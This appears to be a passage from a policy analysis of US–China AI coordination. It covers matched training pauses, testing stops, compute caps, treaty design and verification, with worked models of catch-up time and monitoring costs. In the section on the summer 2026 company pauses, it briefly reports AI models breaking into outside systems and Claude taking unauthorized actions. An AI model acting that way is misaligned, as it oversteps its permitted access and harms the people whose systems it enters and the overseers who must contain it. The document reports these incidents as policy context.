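A stricter requirement would make developers stop improving their models for a fixed time once the models reached a certain capability level, such as being able to carry out a major cyberattack alone. Suppose the leading country is 7 months ahead, both countries progress at the same speed, and each must stop for 3 months of testing when it reaches that level. The table shows progress in months from that level.

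| Month | Event | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The leader reaches the level and stops | 0 | −7 | 7 |
| 3 | The leader resumes | 0 | −4 | 4 |
| 7 | The follower reaches the level | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 10 | The follower has stopped for 3 months | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| 10 | The follower has ignored the rule | 7 | 3 | 4 |

The gap falls from 7 months to 4 while the leader stops for 3 months. It returns to 7 only if the follower also stops for 3 months when it reaches the same capability level. The example ignores diffusion, the follower's gain from knowledge that the leader developed first.

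The final gap equals the original gap, minus the length of the leader's stop, plus the length of the follower's. If the requirement lasted until a model passed its tests, the two stops could differ. A follower that reused the leader's testing methods might need only 1 month and end up 5 months behind. One that needed 5 months to fix its model would end up 9 months behind. A fixed period is therefore easier to keep neutral, but unless the agreement says otherwise, it ends even if the tests show that the model is dangerous.

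Even if both countries stop for the same length of time, the leader regains its full lead only after the follower's stop ends. The lead is below 7 months from the start of the leader's stop until month 10, and for four of those months it is only 4 months. An American government would have to accept this smaller lead before it knew whether China would keep its promise. The lead would shrink further if the agreement set several levels close together. If a second level were 2 months of progress beyond the first, the leader would have to stop again in month 5, and its lead would be down to 2 months when the follower first had to stop.

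As with a rule on testing before release, the wording has to cover the follower's models too. Applying the requirement to any model that reaches a fixed score on an agreed test does this, provided the follower can't hide such a model.

The stop would also slow the frontier by 3 months at each level. Testing that delayed only a model's release, as under the draft American order's 90-day provision, would slow the frontier and reduce the leader's real advantage much less, but it would also protect less against a model that was dangerous inside the laboratory.

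### Which requirements are neutral at current costs

The requirements that reduce capability least are close to neutral even if one side cheats. The table compares full compliance with compliance by the United States alone, using a tolerance of 5 percent on the US–China capability ratio.

| Requirement | Current tax | Both comply | Only the United States complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons filters on hosted models | About 1 percent more computing, and 1 refusal in 2,000 conversations | Neutral | Still neutral |
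| Screening of training data for biological threats | Less than 1 percent of training compute | Neutral, outside biology | Still neutral, outside biology |
| Safety training for reasoning models | 1 to 31 points of accuracy in small experiments | Neutral if both use good methods | Favors China if the loss is large |
| A 3-month stop at a set level | 3 months of progress | Neutral only after the follower's stop | Favors China by 3 months |

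The filters would have failed this test a year earlier, when their overhead was 23.7 percent and one-sided compliance would have reduced American capacity to serve customers by 19 percent. The newer design reduces it by about 1 percent. Research that lowers the overhead can therefore turn a requirement that needs strict verification into one that needs very little, which gives both governments a reason to fund such research and publish the results.

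Several developments could reverse this. Small taxes accumulate, and if each safeguard imposed a 1 percent tax, a country that adopted six while its rival adopted none would exceed the tolerance. Stronger models may also need methods that impose a higher tax. Leike warns in his post that today's training techniques will stop working once models do tasks that people struggle to evaluate. The low refusal rates come from filters for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which few customers ask about. A filter against cyberattacks would have to separate criminals from the many programmers who look for flaws in their own software, so a strict version could refuse far more legitimate work.

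## Training pauses

A country that stops training more capable AI models gives its rival time to catch up, unless the rival stops too. Bessent made this argument on September 8, 2026, according to the Center for American Progress. "We can't pause," he said. "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." That is an argument against a one-country pause. In a matched pause, both countries stop for the same period, so neither gains on the other while both comply. In a slowdown, which AI companies call pacing, training continues more slowly in one country or both.

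### The companies' pauses in the summer of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some training after their models broke into outside systems in July 2026. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release. OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers gathered evidence from smaller runs. It estimated that its new monitoring needed about 20 percent as much computing power as running the monitored models. That overhead is much higher than the roughly 1 percent for Anthropic's weapons filters.

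Anthropic paused its riskier reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks and had resumed most of this training by the end of August, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that the company wanted time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes. Anthropic also moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work.

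Both companies decided for themselves when to stop and restart, and neither stopped all its work (Axios, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions (quoted in Nolan, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, 2026). The pauses can only have shifted the US–China balance slightly, because even a complete two-week stop would use up about a fifteenth of a seven-month lead.

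Companies have rarely been willing to stop for long while their competitors continue. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, called on all laboratories to pause training runs for six months, and none did. Lawfare explains that no laboratory could be confident the others would follow. Anthropic once promised to pause if its models outgrew its safety controls. According to Firstpost, it dropped the promise in February 2026, citing "heightened competition".

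### From pausing to pacing

Anthropic objected to pausing alone in *When AI builds itself*, its June 2026 report on how AI was speeding up AI research. It argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint one (quoted in Dawn). A credible slowdown would require several leading laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and be able to check one another. Anthropic warned that this would be hard because "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (quoted in Quartz, 2026). A week later, OpenAI called for an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

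On July 28 employees of the leading American laboratories published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 of them asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary, Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, later wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". According to *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026), he hoped laboratories would slow down voluntarily until the industry had shared safety standards, and wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

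The most detailed proposal from a company is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive. It has three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, and that coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up the American lead.

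In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on November 30, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants the United States to seek coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls". China would then be slowing down with the chip restrictions still in place, so Beijing might see this arrangement as a way to preserve the American lead.

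Anthropic also made its own promise to wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He assumes that only six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from AI with a critical level of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter in either case, because researchers could keep using the previous model.

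### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2040*, which describes a much longer delay. The group recommends this plan, called "Plan A", but does not predict it. The United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They pause frontier development in 2035, when AI has reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030 in the scenario.

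Plan A therefore combines a slowdown and a matched pause. Under what Axios' *First look* (2026) calls a "verified slowdown", companies in several countries would keep improving their models, but changes that might have taken one year would take perhaps a decade. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that would let the US and China each take their time without fearing that the other was cutting corners.

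Supporters of a pause do not think every pause would help. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that an ineffective pause could use up a country's lead and its political will while computing power accumulated. As a result, AI development could be faster and more dangerous once it resumed. Li Gan's model of November 2026 can be used to work out how quickly the lead would run out.

### How long a leader can stop

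In Gan's model, the follower advances in two ways. Its own research adds a fixed amount of capability each month, and diffusion closes a fixed share of the gap between the two countries. If the leader halts, the follower catches up after this many months:

T = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

G is the capability gap when the leader halts, and a is the capability that the follower adds each month through its own research. δ (delta) is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and ln is the natural logarithm.

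Suppose the gap is 60 units, the follower's own research adds 2 units a month, and diffusion closes 13.3 percent of the gap each month. Diffusion then adds 8 units a month at first, so the follower moves at 10 units a month and is six months behind. At that speed, it would catch a halted leader in six months. But as the gap shrinks, the follower has less to learn from the leader, so its progress slows.

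| Months after the leader halts | Gap | Monthly gain from own research | Monthly gain from diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 2 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 35 | 2 | 4.7 |
| 6 | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 8 | 2 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The follower closes more than two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. Catching up therefore takes 12 months, twice the raw lead of six months.

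Gan reasoned in the opposite direction, starting with the lead and the catch-up time and working out how much diffusion they implied. Both times are judgments from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which suggested a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months. With a six-month lead, diffusion has to supply about 80 percent of the follower's progress when the leader halts. The share would be 94 percent with a four-month lead and 58 percent with an eight-month lead. Nobody has measured this share directly.

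How long the United States could pause training alone depends heavily on the share of Chinese progress that comes from diffusion. If Chinese models are seven months behind, the formula gives a catch-up time of about 14 months when diffusion supplies 80 percent of their progress, just under 10 months when it supplies half, and seven months when it supplies none.

The United States could gain time by slowing China's progress, though such measures would themselves shift the balance. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9 months. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, as tighter chip controls might, lengthens it to 13.3 months.

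### A slowdown by the leader alone

A leader that slows down can stay ahead indefinitely if it still advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research. In the example, both countries first advance at 10 units a month. If the leader slows to 5, the gap shrinks until the follower also advances at 5, with 2 units from its own research and 3 from diffusion. The gap then stays at 22.5 units. The leader has lost more than half of its advantage and could halt completely for only seven months, instead of 12, before the follower caught up.

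If the leader slowed to less than 2 units a month, the follower would eventually overtake it. A slowdown by one country is therefore less risky for the leader than a pause, but still far from balance-neutral.

The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have less capable American models to learn from. In the example, the follower does slow down, from 10 units a month to 5, but the gap still shrinks. The argument therefore shows that a slowdown by one country could delay the global frontier, but not that it would preserve that country's lead.

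### Why a matched pause leaves less time to respond

A matched pause holds the gap at 60 units, but both countries keep installing chips that they could use to restart in secret. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months and that quadrupling it doubles the speed of research. The follower's own research could therefore run twice as fast after one year of the pause and four times as fast after two.

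In the simple formula, raising the follower's own research from 2 units a month to 4 cuts the catch-up time from 12 months to 8.2, and raising it to 8 cuts the time to 5.2. Gan's full model, in which research also speeds up during the catch-up, gives 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two.

The leader would have less than half as much time to discover and respond to a secret program as it had at the start of the pause. The usual comparisons would not show this change, because the best models in both countries would be the same as on the first day, and the ratio of computing power would stay the same if both stocks grew at the same rate. A matched pause can therefore leave the capability gap unchanged and still move the balance toward the follower on the measure that matters most if the agreement fails.

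Inspection standards would have to become stricter over time. If inspectors needed ten months to discover a secret Chinese program, they would find one that started on the first day of the pause early enough for the United States to respond before losing its lead. They would find one that started a year later more than a month too late.

### How much monitoring the two countries would pay for

Gan then asks whether both governments would accept an agreement that needed more and more monitoring. The model uses invented values for the four possible outcomes, and these are the same for both countries.

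| Outcome for a country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances in secret and its rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It keeps waiting while its rival advances | 0.6 |

Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and both countries race. If inspectors discover a secret program in time, the other country resumes training, and the cheater gets only 1.0, the payoff from a race, instead of the 3.2 from cheating undetected. A 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to remove the incentive to cheat, because the expected value of cheating is then 0.68 × 3.2 + 0.32 × 1.0, or about 2.5, the same as the value of complying.

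The less time the follower needs to catch up, the harder inspectors have to search to keep that chance at 32 percent. On the first day of the pause, they could take 31 months on average to find a secret program, but two years later they could take only 15. Gan assumes that the cost of monitoring rises in proportion to the speed of discovery.

| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Cost of monitoring to each country | Value of the agreement after that cost |
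|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Each country gains 1.5 from pausing together instead of racing, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for monitoring. The cost of monitoring reaches that limit at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.9 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating, but it would cost each country more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement.

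The date when cooperation ends is very sensitive to the inputs. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause. If it cost twice as much, the pause could not start. If a country needed two months to restart its training after a discovery, cooperation would end at month 10.9. It would end in the same month if computing power doubled every three months instead of every six.

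A more serious difficulty is the large risk of failure in the example. With a 32 percent chance of discovery, a government that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. Enough monitoring for even a 50 percent chance of discovery on the first day would cost each country 1.56, slightly more than either gains. A government that insisted on more than a 50 percent chance would therefore refuse this pause unless monitoring became cheaper.

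### The modeled risk of catastrophe

Gan's scenario covers the period from the first AI that can automate the engineering work of AI research to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. This takes 18 months at full speed. Gan used as an input the AI Futures Project's judgment that the leader's development during such a period would carry a 75 percent risk of catastrophe. The results therefore illustrate how a pause would change the risk in one very dangerous scenario and do not estimate how likely a catastrophe is.

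The table gives the probability of catastrophe under two assumptions about what happens when the first country reaches the end of the period. Safety research continues during all the pauses.

| Course | The first arrival ends the danger from both countries | The other country continues to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | 80% | 99% |
| Only the leader pauses, for 12 months | 29% | 94% |
| Both pause for 12 months | 27% | – |
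| Both pause for 24 months | 7% | 79% |
| Both pause for 36 months | 2.3% | – |

A one-year pause by the leader alone reduces the risk almost as much as a matched pause if the first arrival ends the danger. But the leader loses its whole advantage, because the follower catches up just as the pause ends. In this model, the main benefit of a matched pause is that it can last longer.

The low figures depend on what the leader does with its AI. Gan suggests that it might end the danger from the follower through a "defensive intervention". That could mean American AI stopping the Chinese program, which Beijing would hardly consider neutral. If the follower instead carries on after the leader has finished, a two-year matched pause still leaves a 79 percent risk, partly because in the model the follower learns about safety only half as fast.

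A smaller danger would also weaken the case for an agreement. If the leader's development at full speed carried a 25 percent risk instead of 75 percent, a race would carry a 28 percent risk. The two countries would then gain less from cooperating and, with the same monitoring cost, would stop cooperating almost immediately.

The game that produces month 18.9 assumes a risk of 10 percent if both countries pause and 40 percent if both race, much lower than the risks in the scenario. With the scenario's figures, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a secret program by racing. The follower would know this, so no amount of monitoring would deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the leader's threat to race believable, and cooperation could then last from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

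### What researchers do during the pause

Most of the benefit of a training pause comes from safety work that makes later models less dangerous. If the leader paused capability research for 12 months but did no safety research and gave all its computing power to customers, the modeled risk of catastrophe would be 71 percent instead of 29. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about the dangers from the weak models of the time, whereas today's models are a "gold mine of insight".

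An agreement could require both countries to do the same amount of safety research and let inspectors check it. In Gan's example, this requirement extends cooperation from month 18.9 to month 25.5, because the pause becomes more valuable to both countries and cheating becomes less tempting. It also lowers the risk after a 36-month pause from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. The extra checks would raise the cost of monitoring, but the agreement would still last longer if the increase were less than 27 percent.

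A slowdown can increase the danger if only the leader adopts it. One rule in the model makes researchers use an AI system from some months earlier, which resembles Amodei's waiting period. Under this rule, the leader's own AI poses a risk of 68 percent instead of 75, but if the follower races, the total risk rises from 80 to 87 percent. The rule causes most of its delay near the end, when AI is most capable, so the follower, which knows less about safety, has time to build an equally dangerous system. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better. If the leader used 5 percent of its computing power for capability research and 25 percent for safety throughout, the total risk would be 41 percent.

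This is a reason to doubt long waiting periods that apply only to American companies. It is not a prediction about Anthropic's 14 days, which are much shorter than a delay of months and apply to a single company.

### What counts as a decisive lead

In Gan's game, the leader loses its strategic position as soon as a cheating follower overtakes it. This may be too pessimistic. In the full model, if the follower starts cheating on the first day of a 36-month pause and the leader waits until the pause ends, the follower moves ahead for a time. But it can no longer learn from the leader, and its own research is only 13 percent as fast as the leader's would be at the same capability and date. After restarting, the leader overtakes the follower and finishes first, in month 39.6.

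Cheating by the follower would then matter only if the follower could exploit a temporary lead, for example by disabling the other country's defenses. Powell's account of relative gains does not settle whether a lead in AI could make an attack worthwhile, and how much monitoring a pause needs depends on the answer.

China would also worry about a secret American program, which would start with a lead. The example assumes that China would always have 12 months to respond, but American computing power would also grow during the pause. If a secret program became decisive after making as much progress as the leader would normally make in the first 12 months, China's time to respond would shrink faster than America's, and cooperation would end at month 12.4.

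The model probably also understates China's ability to advance alone. Its follower does as much research as the leader could do with 1.7 percent of the leader's computing power, whereas AI Frontiers' estimates give China 8 to 11 percent of the American total. If Chinese companies used their chips as efficiently as American ones and devoted the same share to research, their research would be about 30 percent as fast as the leader's. Gan's closest case assumes 27 percent. In that case, the catch-up time starts at 9.1 months and cooperation ends at month 8. If Chinese companies used their chips less efficiently, cooperation would end later, closer to month 18.9.

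### Limiting the growth of computing power

The time to respond shrinks during a matched pause only because computing power keeps growing. If both countries also stopped adding chips, the follower would restart with no more computing power than it had when the pause began, and its catch-up time would stay the same.

Gan assumes that computing power will keep growing. A long pause might slow that growth without any further agreement, since companies that could not train larger models would have less reason to buy chips. They would still need many, though, because the chips that train models also run them for customers. Freezing total computing power would therefore hold back the use of AI in hospitals and offices as well as the training of new models, and it would fix China's supply at roughly a tenth of America's.

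## Compute caps and their verification

One kind of compute cap is a freeze on new chips, which would keep the time to respond from shrinking during a pause. Governments could also limit the computing power used in a single training run, hold the growth of each country's chip stock to an agreed rate, or set a ratio between the two countries' stocks. A cap can also apply to only one country. In March, US officials were considering a limit on the number of H200 chips sold to each Chinese buyer, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026).

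### What each cap does to the balance

Suppose the leader has 100 units of computing power and the follower 10, close to the present ratio, and both would double their stocks every year without an agreement. The table shows their stocks after two years under each cap.

| Agreement | Leader | Follower | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 400 | 40 | 360 | 10 |
| Common ceiling of 100 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 2.5 |
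| Each may add up to 50 units a year | 200 | 40 | 160 | 5 |
| Each may grow by 50 percent a year | 225 | 22.5 | 202.5 | 10 |
| Separate ceilings of 200 and 25 | 200 | 25 | 175 | 8 |

The common ceiling restricts only the leader at first. By the end of the fourth year the follower would also reach 100, and the leader would lose its advantage in computing power. Equal additions also favor the follower, because the limit doesn't restrict it until it can build or buy more than 50 units a year.

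Equal growth rates keep the ratio at 10, but they would favor the leader if the follower had been on course to grow faster. Without the agreement, for example, a follower that tripled its stock every year would have reduced the ratio to 4.4. With separate ceilings, the negotiators choose the ratio.

A cap on the compute used in any single training run narrows the gap between the two countries' best models, but it does not limit how many chips either country has. A leader with ten times as many chips could still train ten times as many models of the permitted size and run ten times as many agents.

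### A draft treaty with a common ceiling

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) give the fullest design for such a cap in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want to stop anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. They would limit the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, that a computer performs during training.

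| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval necessary |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an agreed list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Illegal |
| Above 10²³ FLOP of further training for a model older than the treaty | Illegal |

A cluster of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, the treaty's upper limit. At the same efficiency, 100,000 chips would reach that limit in under three hours. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so the treaty would forbid training even that model again.

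Within 120 days, each country would bring every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into facilities open to inspection. It would also hand over a register of the chips' locations, types and, where available, serial numbers, and update it every 90 days. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data center.

The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's council, and each could veto its decisions. A country suspected of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, take away chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb a data center, and every member would have promised not to retaliate if the attack met the treaty's conditions.

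Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would give up the American lead, though not immediately. American companies could keep running their existing models, which are better than China's, on many more chips. But no American company could extend that lead with a larger training run. Chip sales between members would also be approved by default, which would reverse much of today's US export policy. Sales of chip-making equipment would still need the consent of both governments.

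Scher and colleagues wrote in the draft that people could safely keep using the models of August 2025, because those models did not obviously seem able to do much to advance AI research. That premise now looks weaker. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) expects AI systems to do a substantial share of that research by the time any treaty takes effect. A cap on training alone would then leave the United States with a large advantage in automated research, unless inspectors also checked what people did with existing models.

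### How the limits would end

Finke treats a compute cap as a way to gain time. The parties would raise the ceiling in steps as the dangers came under control, and a high enough ceiling would amount to ending the agreement. None of the arms control and environmental treaties Finke surveyed specifies a condition under which it would end. Most only provide a way for a dissatisfied member to leave.

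Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it. These would have to address AI beyond human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions in time, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. A member could leave earlier after extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data center, so members could respond if a country outside the agreement began to catch up.

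The end of a cap could shift the balance as abruptly as the start. If a limit on training runs expired while the United States still had about ten times as many chips, American companies could train much larger models than Chinese ones within months. Beijing would then have reason to seek an extension and Washington to refuse it. To address this, Scher and colleagues would require a departing country to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. That would remove most of the benefit of leaving but also make governments more reluctant to sign.

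### The 5:5:3 naval ratio

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 set a ratio of 5:5:3 for the capital ships of the United States, Britain and Japan. Japan accepted the 60 percent limit that American planners had insisted on. In return, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen their bases in much of the western Pacific, which made Japan's smaller fleet safer near home. Grieco expected side payments like this in uneven deals.

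*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) found that the naval treaties of the period restrained spending on large warships for over a decade, while the same countries kept spending on other weapons. A cap on training runs could similarly lead companies to put more money into better algorithms and data.

After a minimum term of about 14 years, any member could end the Washington Naval Treaty for all members with two years' notice and without giving a reason. Japan gave notice in 1934. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street Institute, argues that Japan then built freely while its former partners were left with navies designed around the treaty. Those partners could legally build too, but a battleship took years to complete. A country leaving a compute cap would have less of a head start, since its rival could put existing chips back to work on large training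 runs and build new data centers in months.

The naval ratio is a discouraging precedent for AI, mainly because Japan eventually refused to stay at 60 percent of American strength, and a treaty that fixed today's ratio of computing power would hold China at roughly 10 percent. A 5:3 ratio would be easier for Beijing to accept, but it would let China grow from its present 10 units of computing power to 60 if the United States kept 100.

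Beijing will probably also suspect the motive behind any ratio. Leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a struggle in which great powers protect their advantages, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*. They have some grounds for this view. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), a history centered on the Nixon administration's missile defense treaty, shows that policymakers have often sought advantage over a rival as well as stability and disarmament.

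### Whether AI has an equivalent of tonnage

The R Street Institute favors talks with China but opposes binding limits, because AI has "no equivalent of naval tonnage". It argues that a model's parameter count is a poor measure of what the model can do, and that nobody could distinguish a research program that obeyed a treaty from one that broke it, so the side that complied would lose. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which the Soviet Union signed and then violated by secretly building one of the largest biological weapons programs in history.

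Computing power is a better unit for a cap than parameter count. Data centers with more than 100,000 chips are hard to hide because they are large and use a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find centers with about 10,000 chips, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. If China had a million chips, it would need about 50,000 secret ones to shift the national ratio by 5 percent. A data center that large would probably be found, so R Street's objection is weak against a cap on total chips.

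The objection is stronger against a cap on training runs, because a satellite can show that a data center exists but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. It is even stronger against limits on research. Scher cites an analysis that found about half of the algorithmic advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 had needed fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. R Street is also right that computing power is a poor measure of capability, as the small difference in scores between Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max showed. But the naval limits restrained spending even though tonnage did not measure a navy's skill or the quality of its guns.

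The honest side's loss would depend on how long it kept complying. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) argues that Washington typically stays in agreements long after its opponents have stopped observing them. In the example with equal growth rates, a follower that secretly kept doubling its stock would have 40 units after two years instead of 22.5, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 5.6. The follower would have to hide 44 percent of its chips.

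### How better algorithms loosen a cap

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation. A 2024 estimate put the reduction at a factor of three each year. At that rate, five years into a treaty, a developer under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP could train a model that would have needed 243 times as much computation when the treaty began. AI now helps with the research, so the current rate could well be higher. Progress also comes in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the necessary computation by a factor of about seven.

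*Keep the Future Human* (2023), a proposal for limiting AI, would create an international agency, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could lower the ceiling as algorithms improved or raise it once that was safe. To cancel out five years of algorithmic progress at the 2024 rate, the agency would have to lower a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 4 × 10²¹, which is less than the draft treaty allows without approval. The smallest cluster that inspectors had to track would shrink at the same pace, from 16 chips to about five after one year and two after two years.

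Under a common compute cap, better algorithms help whichever country finds them first and keeps them secret. If Chinese algorithms were seven months behind and efficiency tripled every year, an American model at the cap would perform as if it had 1.9 times as much computing power as a Chinese one, so the United States would keep part of its advantage. If laboratories published their methods, the cap would become less restrictive for both countries equally.

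Access to chips affects who makes discoveries. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and some important methods show their full benefit only at scale. That favors American laboratories, which have the chips to run more large experiments. Both countries can make the advances that need only a few chips, which limits this advantage.

The country that gained more from a loosening cap would also have a reason to keep it loose. Under the draft treaty, the head of the technical body could lower the cap in an emergency, but after 30 days either the United States or China could veto the change. Scher and colleagues would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. The ban would close the loophole, but inspectors would have to check laboratories as well as data centers.

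### Why inspections can shift the balance

A state will accept an arms control agreement only if it can be confident of catching a cheater. But the monitoring that provides this confidence can also expose military weaknesses and other secrets. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off and consider it the main reason such agreements are rare.

In their model, one state might arm in secret and the other watches for it. The chance of discovery must be high enough to deter the first state from cheating, but the monitoring must not reveal so much that the second would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement. Suppose deterrence requires a 60 percent chance of discovery, and spies and satellites provide 30 percent. Inspections could supply the rest. If inspections that raised the chance above 50 percent would reveal too much, no agreement is possible. If a more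 discreet method raised that limit to 70 percent, monitoring that gave a 60 to 70 percent chance of discovery would work.

In Gan's model, a training pause ends when monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. Coe and Vaynman think the budget for inspectors is usually trivial compared with the cost of an arms race. In their model, if inspections revealed only whether either side was cheating, two rivals could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat.

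The naval treaties of the 1920s needed no inspections, because shipyards built battleships in the open over several years and spies could count them. Limits on air forces would have required inspectors, because factories could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed what its navy minister called the "bareness of the cupboard". A large data center is as visible as a battleship under construction, but as with an aircraft factory, its use is hard to determine without inspections.

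Better inspection methods later helped the United States and the Soviet Union ban intermediate-range missiles in 1987. American negotiators had first proposed inspections at any time and place, then realized they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own most secret factories. The final treaty let inspectors constantly monitor the perimeter and exits of one missile plant in each country, but not go inside. At the Soviet plant, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving it was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In a later book, Vaynman argues that uncertainty over political events such as a change of leader can also lead rivals who expect deception to try an agreement with intensive verification.

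### What inspectors would check and what they would learn

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that inspectors would have to confirm:

- Developers produced their declared models and outputs in the way they said.
- Those models, and the data and code behind them, meet the agreed rules.
- The declared work accounts for all the computing in known data centers.
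- Nobody has a large hidden data center or an equivalent collection of chips.

Governments could gather evidence of compliance with a compute cap in six largely independent ways. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and ordinary intelligence work. The methods that rely on people could start soon, but the technical ones need substantial research before a government could trust them against a determined rival.

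Each check would reveal something beyond compliance. The last column of the table is a judgment based on the present balance.

| Check | What it confirms | What else it could reveal | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | How many chips a country has, and where | Shortages, suppliers and possible targets | China |
| Power and network measurements | How much the chips worked, and on what kind of task | The size and efficiency of secret projects | United States, slightly |
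| Review of training code and data | The computation and methods in a training run | Unpublished algorithms | United States |
| Auditors and interviews in laboratories | Whether staff are doing banned research | Unpublished ideas, and who the key researchers are | United States |

American officials would learn from a complete chip register how many chips Huawei makes, which outsiders can now estimate only very roughly, and how many American chips had reached China despite the export controls. They could use this information to tighten the controls. China, like Britain in the 1930s, would benefit more from keeping its holdings secret. Beijing would learn less from the American register, because American companies announce many of their largest data centers. Both registers would give a rival a list of places to attack, and the draft treaty explicitly contemplates such attacks.

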